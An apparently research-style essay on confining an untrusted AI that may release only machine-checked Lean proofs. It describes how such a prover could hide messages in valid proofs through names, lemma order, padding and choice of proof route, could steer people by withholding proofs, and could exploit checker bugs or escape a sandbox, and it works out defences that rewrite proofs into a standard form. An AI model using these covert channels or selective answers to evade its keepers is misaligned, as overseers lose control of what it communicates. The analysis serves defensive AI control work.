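# Hidden messages and selective answers in the valid proofs of a boxed AI

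## An untrusted prover, a trusted checker and what the checker does not control

A formal proof is a mathematical argument written in an artificial language, in such detail that a computer can confirm every step. Mathematicians' published proofs skip whatever an expert can fill in, but every line of a formal proof is an axiom, a definition or an earlier theorem, or follows from previous lines by one of a short list of rules. People write formal proofs with programs called proof assistants. AI systems now write them too, many of them in Lean, an open-source proof assistant that is also a programming language.

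Formal proofs suggest a way to get some use out of an untrusted AI. If people seal the AI off from the world and let out only proofs that a small trusted program has checked, the theorems they receive are true whatever the AI's goals are. The weakness is that a theorem usually has many valid proofs, and the check does not constrain which one the AI picks, how it writes that proof, or which theorems it leaves unproved.

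### What a checker verifies

Lean treats a statement as a type, roughly a description of what would count as evidence for it, and a proof as a term, a piece of data that must have that type. The kernel, a comparatively small program at the centre of Lean, computes the type of the term it receives and accepts the term if that type matches the statement. Most of what a Lean user types calls tactics, which are programs that search for steps and assemble the term. Some tactics are long and complicated, but *Trust*, an online guide to what Lean users have to take on faith, explains that they need no trust because they must end by producing a term for the kernel. Likewise, an AI's methods and motives have no bearing on whether the term it produces is a proof.

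Checking a proof is easy in the same way that confirming a factorisation is easy. Finding the two factors of 8,051 takes some trial and error, while confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. Kang and Kim (2026) explain the logical version in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*. Prf(p, σ) means "p is a proof of the sentence σ". For any given p and σ, a computer can decide whether this is true within a number of steps known in advance. A single valid p is enough to show that σ has a proof, written ∃p Prf(p, σ), but Alonzo Church showed in 1936 that no program can decide for every σ whether a proof exists.

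Kang and Kim then prove that a clever AI does not change this. When any computable source of candidate proofs is combined with a checker and a rule for giving up, the resulting program is always right when it answers "yes" but wrongly answers "no" for infinitely many theorems. (If there were only finitely many such theorems, one could store them in a table and have the program that Church ruled out.) So when an AI returns no proof, it is hard to tell why. The statement may have no proof, the search may have run out of time, or the AI may have found a proof and withheld it.

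### The arrangement and its main assumption

The *prover* is the untrusted AI in the box. The *checker* is the small trusted program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows the rules. The *gate* stands between the prover and the outside, and consists of the checker and a rule for what to release, which might be the whole proof, a rewritten version of it, or a bare yes or no. The *recipient* is whoever or whatever uses the gate's output. Someone outside the box has to write the formal statement of the theorem, since no checker can verify that a formal statement means what its author intended.

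Lean's developers already offer something close to the checking half of a gate. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, uses "malicious" for code that goes out of its way to mislead the user, and puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in that class. It recommends a tool called comparator for defending against seriously malicious proofs. The user writes the theorem in a trusted file. Comparator builds the submitted proof inside a sandbox and exports the bare term. It then checks the term with the kernel outside the sandbox and confirms that the term proves the statement in the trusted file, not a similar one.

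The analysis of hidden messages assumes that the checker is sound, meaning that it accepts only valid proofs, and that the prover cannot subvert it. If the checker is unsound, the prover can get a false theorem accepted, and recipients lose the only guarantee the arrangement offers. If the prover can take over the checker, it can send out anything, regardless of the rules on the form of proofs.

Events of 2026 show how hard this assumption is to meet. According to Openwall (2026), a security advisory, a repository with a purported disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, appeared on 25 July, and a programmer identified the kernel bug behind it three days later. The bug allowed a malicious program to get any theorem past the kernel, even through comparator, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). In September the developers fixed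 three more flaws that allowed a proof of "False", which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported using the company's internal models. According to the notes for that release, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), the flaws matter for proofs from an untrusted source but not for people who check only their own code. They therefore matter for checking proofs from a boxed AI, which is an untrusted source.

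A checker's display can also mislead. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reproduces a nonsensical proof that Lean displayed with the blue marks of a verified theorem. The firm traces the fault to a string-handling function, not to an unsound kernel. Running several independent checkers helps, though Ramana Kumar, who discovered the July bug, showed that one proof can exploit separate bugs in two checkers at once. A designer therefore has to do separate work to justify assuming that the checker is sound. The assumption is still worth making, because hidden messages remain a problem even when the checker is perfect.

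The box must also keep the prover contained, because a prover that can reach the internet has no need to hide anything in a proof. Kang and Kim recount that in July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents in a sealed-off environment where only the package registry, the part that fetches software, could reach the internet. The agents escaped through the registry, and about 700 of them went on to attack the AI company Hugging Face.

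### Two proofs of one theorem

In Lean, one can prove an "or" statement by proving either side and marking which side it was. The theorem "7 is prime or 8 is even" therefore has a valid proof marked *left*, which shows that 7 is prime, and another marked *right*, which shows that 8 is even. The checker accepts both. A prover that can determine whether a certain bank's software has a certain flaw could use its choice of proof to send the answer to an accomplice outside who expects *left* for yes and *right* for no.

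Less trivial theorems give the prover more choices. For example, the first n odd numbers add up to n² (1 + 3 + 5 = 9). The prover can show this by induction, adding one odd number at a time. It can also write the sum forwards and then backwards underneath. Each of the n columns then adds up to 2n, so twice the sum is 2n². These are different *proof routes*. On either route, the prover also chooses the variable names, the order of the lemmas, and whether to prove a few things it never uses. Any feature of the output that the prover can vary like this is a *channel*, and the number of outputs a recipient can tell apart limits how many bits the channel carries.

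### Leak and influence

A *leak* is information that passes from the prover to a recipient beyond the fact that the theorem is true. *Influence* is the change in what recipients believe or do that results from the prover's choices. A recipient may decode a message and ignore it, which is a leak without influence. A proof with nothing hidden in it can also have a large influence. If the prover delivered a theorem that a widely used cipher is weak, engineers would rush to replace the cipher, and the prover would have caused this by choosing to deliver the theorem when it could have stayed silent.

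*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a paper about confined AIs that only answer questions, distinguishes hidden messages from influence through the content of answers. Restricting the AI to "yes", "no" and "undetermined" slows any attempt to persuade its keepers and leaves less room for a secret message, but the AI can still steer people through what it answers.

How much hidden messages and selective answers matter depends on who receives the proof. Besides the verdict, a human reader takes in the comments and ideas, and forms an impression of which techniques are promising. A program takes in less but may act on it without human review. For example, a proof that a conflict-free railway timetable exists may well contain one. If a scheduling program runs trains by that timetable, the prover has chosen which of the valid timetables is used. Openwall's advisory already treats AI-generated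 proofs and software that ships with its own proofs as a supply-chain security issue.

A later AI that trains on the proofs is the hardest recipient to judge. In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues that AI systems can work out a shared code from what they both know about the world, without agreeing on it beforehand, and that an outside observer generally cannot predict the conventions they have learnt. He reports no experiment, but if he is right, the accomplice in the example of 7 and 8 would not need to have had any contact with the prover.

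### Where the problem comes from

The computer scientist Butler Lampson posed the general problem in 1973 and called it the confinement problem. In his example, as Schroeder de Witt retells it, a customer gives confidential data to a service program, which issues a bill and sends a copy to the program's owner. The owner must not learn the data, but a dishonest program can hide some of it in the amount of the bill, because 100.37 and 100.38 look equally plausible to the customer. Some channels can be removed. Here, the customer can draw up the bill herself and let the owner only accept or reject it. Where a channel can't be removed, Lampson suggested reducing its capacity as far as possible while keeping the system useful.

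Like the bill, a proof from a boxed AI is a legitimate output with some room for variation. Lampson's customer has a secret to protect, but the keeper of a boxed AI may have none and worries instead about what the AI might tell people or get them to do. Schroeder de Witt adds to Lampson's account that limiting the leak does not necessarily limit the harm, because a program that reasons about consequences can use its last remaining bit to reveal the single most damaging fact.

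Ten years after Lampson, Gustavus Simmons brought the problem into cryptography with *The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel*, presented in 1983. Two prisoners in separate cells want to plan an escape, and the warden lets them exchange letters only if he can read every one. The prisoners insist on adding an authentication code to each letter because they fear forgeries. The warden agrees because he can verify that the code matches the innocent text. Simmons showed that when a letter has several valid codes, the prisoners can send a hidden message through their choice of code, even if the warden verifies everything. In the case of a boxed AI, the theorem corresponds to the letter, the proof to the code, and the proof checker to the warden.

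The application to AI came from Paul Christiano's *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010), which proposed running a dangerous AI under homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on data without decrypting it, so that the computation has no detectable effect on anything outside. When the AI has finished, its keepers decrypt one bit, which shows whether the output passes an automatic test. If the output fails, they see nothing more.

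Christiano's main example was an AI that designs a safe successor, but he noted that the box could also be used for other problems with checkable answers. If a problem has a unique and verifiably correct answer, the keepers can ask for it and look only at an output that passes the check. When there are several solutions, the AI can influence the keepers by choosing which one to provide, and he counted this among the "limited channels of influence" that come with more useful questions. Theorem-proving problems nearly always have several solutions. A commenter under the post also asked whether anyone would trust a proof system enough to act on a proof from a hostile superintelligence, a question that the kernel bugs of 2026 make more practical.

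### AI-written proofs in 2026

No AI in 2010 could have filled the prover's role. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, in 372 families of related results, from one unreleased model. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, and that the release included Lean versions of many of the proofs. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that a day later the company withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, and that about 42 per cent of the main results have a formal proof. Formal checking is meant to catch sign errors, so demand for it will probably grow. Kang and Kim note that the catalogue of Lean versions lists its review status as unchecked.

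Other companies have similar systems. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) mentions advances at Anthropic and Google as well as OpenAI. Anthropic describes a single Lean proof by its model Claude that contains 29,511 theorems and runs to about 13 million lines, or 10.5 million without generated boilerplate. The proof relies on three standard axioms, and both comparator and the independent checker nanoda accepted it. Hardly anyone will read 13 million lines, and most of what a prover could vary in them doesn't affect whether the checkers accept the proof.

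Nothing suggests that any of these proofs hides a message. OpenAI's release also did not pass through a gate of the kind described above, since people organised the catalogue and edited at least one of the papers. The release still illustrates the prover's two freedoms. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that a family can include alternative proofs of a result, so for some theorems the model had more than one proof to give. OpenAI had also given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and the public has seen no manuscript for most of them. An outsider cannot tell from the catalogue alone which of those the model was unable to solve.

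## How to count the messages a valid proof can carry

A prover with two valid proofs of one theorem can send one bit by choosing between them. For example, it can prove "7 is prime or 8 is even" by proving the *left* or the *right* side. Longer proofs offer far more choices. To find how much information all those choices could carry together, a designer can count the outputs a recipient could receive. This doesn't require guessing how a particular AI would hide a message, or whether it would want to.

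### The capacity bound

Suppose the gate can release N outputs that a recipient can tell apart. The recipient learns only one thing from the prover, which of the N outputs arrived. To send one of K messages without error, the prover needs a different output for each message, so K cannot be larger than N. The output can therefore carry at most log₂ N bits (the number of doublings it takes to get from 1 to N).

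Silence counts as one of the N outputs, because it can be a signal too. If there are seven acceptable proofs and the gate may also release nothing, N is 8 and the capacity is 3 bits. N also has to count any other differences the recipient can observe. If the recipient sees on which of four days a proof arrives, there are 7 × 4 + 1 = 29 outputs, or nearly 5 bits.

The same limit applies to a recipient who only guesses. Suppose the prover knows a secret, and the recipient's best guess without any output is right with probability V. For any one output, the probability that it arrives and the recipient then guesses correctly is at most V, because no value of the secret has a probability above V. Across all N outputs, the recipient's chance of guessing correctly is therefore at most N × V. If the secret is equally likely to be any of 1,024 numbers and the gate has 8 outputs, the recipient's chance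 rises from 1 in 1,024 to at most 8 in 1,024, an eightfold improvement, which is again 3 bits.

Computer scientists study questions like this in a field called quantitative information flow, which covers how much a program's output reveals about its secret input. *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (Smith, 2009) measures the leak by how much the output improves an adversary's chance of guessing the secret in one try. It proves that if the program uses no randomness and all values of the secret are equally likely, the leak is exactly log₂ of the number of possible outputs. For example, an election system that publishes only how many of 1,000 voters chose candidate A has 1,001 possible outputs, so it leaks about 10 of the 1,000 bits that describe the individual votes.

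Later work removes the restrictions. *Compositional security and collateral leakage* (2016) reports that the leak is never larger than the worst case for Smith's single guess, whatever the observer believes beforehand and however guesses are valued. A designer therefore doesn't need to know what recipients already believe or what they stand to gain. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (2022) limits the leak to the logarithm of a sum with one term for each output. Each term is the highest probability of that output under any value of the secret. No term can exceed 1, so the sum cannot exceed N. The sum can be smaller if the gate adds randomness. If a gate ignored the prover and picked one of the N outputs uniformly at random, each term would be 1/N, so the sum would be 1 and the leak would be zero.

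### Why the worst case is safer than the average

The more familiar measure, mutual information, is an average over all outputs, weighted by their probability. Smith shows how badly it can mislead with two small programs, here given a 64-bit secret number. The first prints the whole secret if it is divisible by 8, and otherwise prints 1. The second always prints the last nine bits. The first leaks about 8.2 bits on average and the second leaks 9, so the second looks slightly worse. But the first reveals the entire secret one time in eight, while the second leaves an adversary with one chance in 2⁵⁵ of guessing it. Counting outputs ranks the programs correctly, giving about 61 bits for the first and 9 for the second.

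Averages are also unreliable for a boxed AI because the prover decides how often each output occurs. A prover might send the same innocuous proof 999 times in 1,000 and one of 2¹⁰⁰ others the remaining time. It would convey an average of about 0.11 bits per proof, but a single deviation could carry 100 bits. A keeper who measured the average over several hundred proofs might well see no variation at all. The count doesn't depend on how often the prover sends each proof. Smith also proves that log₂ N is the highest value the average can reach under any distribution of the secret, so a designer who uses the count has already allowed for the worst frequencies the prover could choose.

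The count doesn't capture some differences between programs. Smith compares the program that sometimes prints everything with one that always prints all but the last three bits, and their counts are almost identical. An adversary who may guess several times would prefer the program that always leaves three bits open. One who sets off an alarm with a wrong guess might prefer the other, because it shows him when he knows the answer. The count limits how much a message can contain, but it doesn't measure how much damage a short message can do.

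### The channels in a proof file

Gates that check AI-written proofs are already in use, though for other purposes. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI agents on conjectures, accepts a submission only if it passes comparator. An agent would gain nothing by tampering with its own copy of Lean or the mathematical library, because only the submission's Lean source leaves the agent's container. Comparator is there to stop cheating, and it does so without restricting how the agent names or orders its lemmas.

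The source of a formal proof has at least seven channels:

| Channel | What the prover can vary | How much it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Comments and spacing | Text that the checker skips, blank lines, indentation | 6 bits per character if there are 64 characters to choose from |
| Names | What the variables and lemmas are called | log₂ of the number of permitted names, for each name |
| Order of independent lemmas | Which comes first when neither relies on the other | log₂ n! for n lemmas (n! is the number of ways to order n things) |
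| Interchangeable steps | For example, whether to rewrite an equation from left to right or from right to left | 1 bit for each step with two forms |
| Unused steps | True statements that the proof never relies on | Grows with the permitted length |
| Division into lemmas | Whether an intermediate result becomes a lemma or stays inside a longer argument | Up to 1 bit for each place where the prover could make a cut |
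| Proof route | The mathematical idea, such as induction or pairing up terms | log₂ of the number of routes the prover can find |

If the gate releases only the bare term that the kernel checks, the comments and spacing disappear, but most of the other channels remain. The proof route differs from the other channels because it is part of the mathematics. *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* (Tailor, 2026) makes a similar distinction for messages between AI agents. A sender can hide bits in its choice among synonymous tool names, in the order of data fields, and in its choice among plans that would all work. Requiring one fixed format largely eliminates the first two, but the choice of plan remains. The next section covers how a gate can do the same to proofs.

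### A worked example

When choices are independent, the numbers of possibilities multiply and the bits add. Consider a proof of modest size in which the prover has three kinds of freedom:

- It picks 12 names, each from a list of 1,024. One name is worth log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, so twelve are worth 120 bits.
- It has 10 lemmas, none of which relies on another, and can put them in any order. There are 10! = 3,628,800 orders, and log₂ of that is about 21.8 bits.
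- It has 15 steps that it can each write in two equivalent ways, which gives 15 bits.

The total is 156.8 bits, so the prover can write this one proof in roughly 1.6 × 10⁴⁷ ways, all of which the checker accepts. Counting "nothing" as well adds only one to that number. A common type of encryption key has 128 bits, so the proof could carry one with 28 bits to spare.

Small changes to the rules don't reduce the total by much. If Lean requires the twelve names to differ from one another, the total falls by less than a tenth of a bit. If five of the lemmas have to come before the other five, 5! × 5! = 14,400 orders remain, and the ordering still carries 13.8 bits. The names contribute the most bits, even though they have no mathematical content.

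Larger proofs can carry much longer messages. The Lean proof by Claude mentioned earlier contains 29,511 theorems. If the prover could choose between just two acceptable names for each theorem, the names alone could carry 29,511 bits, or about 3.7 kilobytes, which is a page or two of plain text.

Adding up channels has a weakness as a safety argument, because the designer may have missed some. The 157 bits come from the three listed freedoms alone, and a real file would also leave room for hidden bits in its spacing, cuts and route. To get an upper bound, the designer has to count all possible outputs. A file of at most 8,000 bytes can carry barely more than 64,000 bits whatever the prover does, because there are only about 2^64,000 such files to choose from. The true figure is between 157 and about 64,000 bits, and to close the gap the designer needs rules that fix how the prover must write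 the proof.

### Padding and length

The maximum size of a hidden message depends on the proof's length because a prover can always add material that doesn't affect the proof's validity. For example, 1,000 characters of comments, each chosen freely from 64 symbols, can carry 6,000 bits, and doubling the text doubles that capacity.

A prover can still hide a message in a proof after the comments are deleted, by adding a lemma which states that some 100-digit number equals itself. The checker accepts the lemma whatever the number is, so the choice of number can carry about 332 bits. A gate could delete every lemma that the final theorem doesn't rely on, but the prover could then hide the message in steps that the proof does use. For instance, it could add a large number to both sides of an equation and subtract it two lines later. The proof is valid whichever number the prover picks, so this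 choice can carry information too.

If a gate allows free padding, the capacity grows roughly in proportion to the permitted length, and it is unlimited if the length is. A cap on length is the easiest restriction to impose, but it is weak on its own because it has to leave room for the longest honest proof. Any prover that finds a shorter proof can fill the remaining space with padding.

### Capacity and undetectability

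A message can fit into a proof and still be easy to notice. If the prover in the worked example gives its lemmas names that look like random strings, it may use all 120 bits, but anyone who opens the file will wonder why it chose them. Steganography is the practice of hiding a message so that nobody suspects it exists, and cryptographers have worked out what it requires.

The central requirement is that innocent messages already vary. The cryptographer Christian Cachin expressed this with two probability distributions, one for innocent messages and one for messages with something hidden in them. *Provably Secure Steganography* (2009), by Hopper, von Ahn and Langford, describes his definition, under which hiding is secure if the relative entropy between the two distributions, a measure of how far apart they are, is small. When it is zero, the distributions are identical and, as Schroeder de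 Witt told Quanta Magazine, "you cannot rely on statistical analysis" to find the secret.

Suppose honest provers mark *left* half the time, and a prover hiding a message marks it three-quarters of the time. The relative entropy is about 0.19 bits per proof. One proof gives the keeper very little evidence, but after a hundred independent proofs, a keeper who knows both rates will typically find that the evidence favours a hidden message by hundreds of thousands to one.

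Hopper and colleagues define security against a warden with limited computing power. The warden receives either ordinary messages or messages with hidden content and has to tell which. The warden knows the distribution of ordinary messages and the hiding method, and picks the hidden text, but doesn't have the secret key that sender and receiver share. Hopper and colleagues prove that senders can hide messages from every warden with realistic computing power if ordinary messages vary enough and one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, and most of cryptography already relies on them. *Efficient Steganography with Provable Security Guarantees* (Kiayias, Raekow and colleagues, 2009) uses a similar game and scores the warden by how far the success rate departs from the one-half expected from guessing.

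The measure of "enough" is min-entropy, which depends only on how likely the most common ordinary message is. If the most common proof of a theorem turns up once in 1,024 times, the min-entropy is 10 bits. If every honest prover writes the same proof, the min-entropy is zero, and any other proof stands out. A theorem whose proofs could carry 157 bits may have a min-entropy of 10 bits or even zero.

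Hopper and colleagues also prove that a sender who tries to hide more bits than the min-entropy can be detected. Suppose the min-entropy is 10 bits, so the most common proof normally appears once in 1,024 times, and a prover tries to send any of 2,048 messages, which takes 11 bits. The receiver must be able to tell the messages apart, so the most common proof can stand for only one of them at a time. Averaged over all the messages, that proof therefore appears at most once in 2,048 times, half its normal rate. For at least one message, a warden who counts how often the proof appears will notice the shortage.

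This helps the keeper of a boxed AI less than it might seem. The test used to prove it takes about a million samples of ordinary output and another million for each of the 2,048 messages, and the warden chooses what the sender hides. A keeper usually has only one proof of each theorem. The keeper also may not know what an ordinary proof would look like, because nobody else has proved the theorem and the AI that did is under suspicion. And if the proof is already public when someone notices the odd names, the recipient has the message. It's safer to restrict how many messages a proof can carry, because the limit of log₂ N holds whether or not the keeper notices anything.

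### Does a message matter if nobody can read it?

Another objection is that this counting overstates the danger. A hidden message is useful only if something outside the box can detect and interpret it. According to this objection, the gate can use the same methods to block any message that outside systems can read, and a message they cannot read has no effect.

The first half of this is right. Without a *shared code*, a rule that the prover and the recipient both use to connect outputs with meanings, the 157 bits in the example are just an odd choice of names. The second half holds only if the gate has everything that the recipient has. A recipient with a secret key can read a message hidden in a proof that looks ordinary to a gate without the key. More computing power does not necessarily help the gate. Kiayias and colleagues show that the hiding is secure even against a warden with unlimited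 time, as long as the key is long enough in proportion to the length of the message and the parties use it for only one message.

A boxed prover has had no chance to agree on a key since it was sealed off, so the dispute is about where else a code could come from. The prover may have acquired one in training, in which case a second copy of the same model outside the box would have it too. If AI systems can derive a convention from shared knowledge of the world, as Schroeder de Witt argues, they would not need even a code from training. A code can also be public. An English sentence in a comment, or a lemma whose name is a warning, needs no prior agreement. The objection is strongest for these messages, because a gate can check for English as easily as a reader can.

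The weight of the objection therefore depends on who will see the output. If a proof goes only to one simple program, which uses it and deletes it, the designer can inspect that program and may reasonably conclude that it shares no code with the prover. A published proof is available to everyone, including AI systems that don't exist yet, and nobody can rule out that one of them will share a code with the prover. In that case the designer does better to limit the number of bits that neither the theorem nor the release rule determines, because that limit holds for every recipient.

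A prover and recipient who share a code can use this capacity in practice. If the gate would accept any of M proofs of a theorem, and both parties number those proofs in the same way, the prover can send a message by choosing the proof with the matching number. The recipient looks up the number and receives log₂ M bits without error. The checker will not reject the proof, because all M are valid. Tailor states the corresponding result for AI agents. If colluding agents can signal through their choice among M permitted alternatives with negligible error, about log₂ M bits leak. With seven acceptable proofs, the prover is guaranteed 2.8 bits. The upper limit is 3 bits because it also counts silence as a possible message.

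M includes only proofs that the prover can find. Any program can produce all the variants of names and orderings, but new proof routes are much harder to find. A theorem may have thousands of routes and the prover may know only two, but two are enough to send some information. Tailor points out that a narrower format does not stop a leak while real alternatives remain. For the sum of the first n odd numbers, a gate could fix every name, ordering and space, and the prover could still send one bit by choosing between induction and writing the sum backwards.

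## Rewriting proofs into a standard form

A gate can close most of the channels in a proof file by rewriting every proof before releasing it. The aim is a *standard form*, one fixed way of writing a proof down, so that proofs which differ only in how the prover wrote them come out as the same file. If the prover can write a proof in 1,000 ways and the gate turns all 1,000 into one file, the recipient learns nothing from the version the prover picked. (Cryptographers sometimes overwrite the prover's choices with random ones instead.)

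The rewriting program should be deterministic, so that the same input always gives the same output. Such a program can turn two different inputs into the same output, but it can never increase the number of distinguishable outputs. The kernel can check the rewritten proof again, so people have to rely on the program only to close the channels, not for the truth of the theorem. A bug that makes the program treat two versions of one proof differently could leave a channel open without causing an error message, because the kernel would accept both results.

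### Comments, names and order

The gate first deletes the comments and prints the rest of the proof with fixed spacing. Deleting the comments removes the prover's easiest way to address readers, though they also lose anything it explained in plain language.

The gate next standardizes names. For variables, it can use a notation from the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn, which replaces each variable with a number that shows how far back the proof introduced it. "For every x and every y, x + y = y + x" becomes "for every, for every, #1 + #0 = #0 + #1", where #0 is the most recent variable and #1 the one before it. The result is the same if the prover calls its variables p and q. The prover's own lemmas become lemma 1, lemma 2 and so on. In the worked example above, names carried 120 of the 156.8 bits, so this step leaves 36.8.

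Names also account for much of the visible difference between one author's proofs and another's. In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) trained a simple language model on the source code of mathlib, Lean's main library, and measured how much harder OpenAI's proofs were to predict than mathlib's. About 76 per cent of the extra difficulty came from names.

Lemmas that don't rely on one another can come in any order, so the gate has to impose one. It can take the lemmas that rely on no others, sort them alphabetically by their statements and proofs, and number them. It then does the same for the lemmas that rely only on these, and continues until it reaches the theorem. This removes another 21.8 bits from the worked example and leaves 15. Readers lose little, though another order might make the argument easier to follow.

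Much of the necessary software exists. *AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026) describes a cloud service whose tools rename lemmas, merge duplicates and place each lemma after the ones it relies on. Its developers built it for AI companies that process millions of proofs, and they left out defences against some rare kinds of adversarial input to keep it fast. A gate could use the same methods but would need a stricter checker, such as comparator.

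### Unused steps and the proof term

To remove padding, the gate starts from the final theorem, marks every lemma that it relies on directly or indirectly, and deletes the rest. Within a proof, it can remove one step at a time and test whether the checker still accepts what remains. Many AI-written proofs contain steps that can be removed this way. In one training run of the system in *NanoProof* (2026), a similar procedure simplified 59 per cent of the proofs that had more than one step.

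The gate has to test steps for deletion in a fixed order, because if either of two steps would be enough without the other, it deletes the one it tests first. It also has to renumber the lemmas afterwards, because a gap between lemma 3 and lemma 7 would reveal how many it had deleted. Deleting unused steps rarely hurts readers, although it may remove an example that the prover included as an illustration.

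The gate can then release the low-level proof term instead of the script of tactics that produced it. Several scripts can produce the same term, so releasing the term removes the choice among them. Lean's terms still store a display name for every variable, which the kernel ignores, so the gate has to blank those names too.

This step makes proofs much harder to read. A script may settle a piece of arithmetic with one word, *omega*, but the term contains the whole certificate the tactic generates to justify its answer. In a sample of 96 projects from OpenAI's release, Aryal found that such certificates made up 32 per cent of all proof steps, compared with 9 per cent in mathlib.

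Some small choices also remain in the term. The 15 bits left in the worked example come from steps with two equivalent forms, which usually produce different terms. A designer can add a rule that always picks one of the two forms, but has to think of each pair in advance.

### Unfolding lemmas

Suppose a ≤ b and b ≤ c, and the theorem is a ≤ c + 1. The prover can first prove the lemma a ≤ c and then use it, or it can write the whole argument as one expression. Logicians call the use of such a lemma a *cut*. A gate can remove this choice by replacing each use of a lemma with the lemma's proof. Gerhard Gentzen showed in 1935 that one can eliminate every cut in standard systems of logic. A closely related procedure, *normalisation*, also removes detours such as proving "A and B" only to extract A again.

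If a proof uses a lemma only once, unfolding the lemma makes the proof slightly shorter. AI-written proofs usually use a lemma only once. Aryal found that 82 per cent of the intermediate claims in OpenAI's proofs served exactly one later step, and that 40 per cent of the proofs were larger with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13 per cent for mathlib.

Unfolding copies a lemma each time a proof uses it, and the copies multiply when lemmas use other lemmas. For example, suppose the theorem is that one can reach stair 2ⁿ of a staircase, given that one can always climb from any stair to the next. A proof without lemmas has to go through all 2ⁿ steps, but a proof with lemmas can show that one can climb two stairs from anywhere, use this twice to get four, use that twice to get eight, and so on. For n = 40, forty short lemmas replace about 1.1 trillion steps. *Algorithmic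 Introduction of Quantified Cuts* (2014) proves bounds of this kind for one family of theorems. The shortest proofs without lemmas have more than 2ⁿ steps, while the length of proofs with lemmas grows only in proportion to n.

Richard Statman and V. P. Orevkov found far worse cases around 1980, in which the proof without lemmas outgrows any tower of exponentials with a fixed number of levels, such as 2^(2^(2^n)). *Proof Theory of Quantifier Shifts* (2026) states the result for even the smallest proofs without lemmas, so a better unfolding program wouldn't help. In 1984 the philosopher George Boolos gave an example whose proof takes a few pages with lemmas but would not fit in the physical universe without them.

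Proofs in ordinary mathematics usually grow much less. According to Aryal, unfolding all of a project's own lemmas roughly doubles the length of the median project in mathlib and nearly triples it in OpenAI's release. But a few proofs in mathlib contain hundreds of nested claims, and unfolding those claims would make the proofs 2³⁰⁰ to 2⁴⁵⁰ times as long.

A gate can avoid most of this growth by storing each distinct part of the unfolded proof once and pointing to it wherever it recurs. This reintroduces lemmas, but the gate determines where they go. The result depends only on the unfolded proof, so the way the prover divided its argument into lemmas no longer matters. Aryal measured proofs this way and allowed each one up to 200,000 distinct parts. Only 10 of 254,147 mathlib proofs needed more. One proof about a matrix determinant had 561,653 parts when unfolded, of which 8,156 were distinct.

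Aryal's program isn't ready for use in a gate. It doesn't remove certain detours that appear only during unfolding, which affects about 2 per cent of OpenAI's proofs. It also went through four versions before its measurements agreed with a theorem they had to satisfy, which suggests that a rewriting program can easily contain mistakes.

Whatever limit the gate sets, some proofs will exceed it, and a prover can write such a proof on purpose. If the gate then released the original, it would reopen every channel it had closed, so it should release nothing. This adds no capacity because the count of possible outputs already includes silence.

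### Why the proof route survives

If the gate applies its rules in a fixed order, each proof has one normal form, but a theorem can still have many normal proofs. The *left* and *right* proofs of "7 is prime or 8 is even" contain no lemma or detour that the gate could remove, and unfolding cannot turn one into the other.

Even a trivial theorem can have infinitely many normal proofs. One example is "if A is true, and A implies A, then A is true". The prover can conclude A at once, or it can apply the implication one or more times first. Normalisation doesn't shorten any of these proofs, because the implication is one of the theorem's assumptions and can be used any number of times. If the gate allows up to 1,023 applications, there are 1,024 normal proofs, so the prover can send 10 bits.

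Detours that use library facts also survive. A prover can hide a message in a number that it adds to both sides of an equation and later subtracts. The subtraction relies on a library fact about addition, which the gate doesn't unfold, so the number stays in the normal form. A designer can write a rule against this trick, but there are many others like it, so the gate still needs a cap on length.

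In Tailor's tests with AI agents, a fixed message format likewise made hidden signals harder to recover only up to a point.

Rewriting can still greatly reduce how much information a proof can hide. If the rules removed every pointless detour and the prover had eight routes to the theorem to choose from, the choice of route would carry 3 bits, compared with 157 for the wording of the proof in the worked example. To remove those 3 bits too, the gate would have to accept only one proof of each theorem, such as the shortest.

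### Letting a trusted prover find its own proof

A gate can also discard the prover's argument and keep only a hint, which is the prover's list of the library facts its proof uses. A trusted automatic prover then tries to prove the theorem from that list. If it succeeds, the gate releases the trusted prover's proof. Different proofs that use the same facts therefore lead to the same output.

Isabelle, another proof assistant, already does this for reliability. Its tool Sledgehammer sends a goal and several hundred possibly relevant facts to powerful external provers. Bartl, Blanchette and Nipkow (2025) explain in *Exploiting Instantiations from Paramodulation Proofs in Isabelle/HOL* that when an external prover finds a proof, Sledgehammer typically discards its structure and gives Metis, a weaker prover built into Isabelle, only the list of facts the proof used. Metis must then prove the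 goal itself, so users don't have to trust the external provers. In the paper's example, the external prover receives 512 facts and uses three. Sledgehammer finds that two are enough, and Metis proves the goal from them in 23 milliseconds.

This usually works when the list contains the right facts. Bartl and colleagues ran Sledgehammer on 5,000 goals, and the external provers found proofs for 3,373 of them. Metis rebuilt 92.7 per cent of these from the facts alone. Every reconstruction method failed for 164 of them, or just under 5 per cent.

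The recipient sees only what the trusted prover produces from the hint, so the number of possible hints limits how much can leak. A library of 200,000 facts, somewhat smaller than mathlib, allows 200,000 × 199,999 × 199,998 × 199,997 × 199,996 ordered lists of five facts. If order doesn't matter, the number of possible hints is smaller by a factor of 5! = 120.

| What the prover may pass on | Possible hints | Bits |
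|---|---|---|
| Five facts from 200,000, in any order it likes | 3.2 × 10²⁶ | 88 |
| Five facts from 200,000, which the gate sorts | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 81 |
| Five facts from a trusted shortlist of 64, which the gate sorts | 7,624,512 | 23 |
| Nothing | 1 | 0 |

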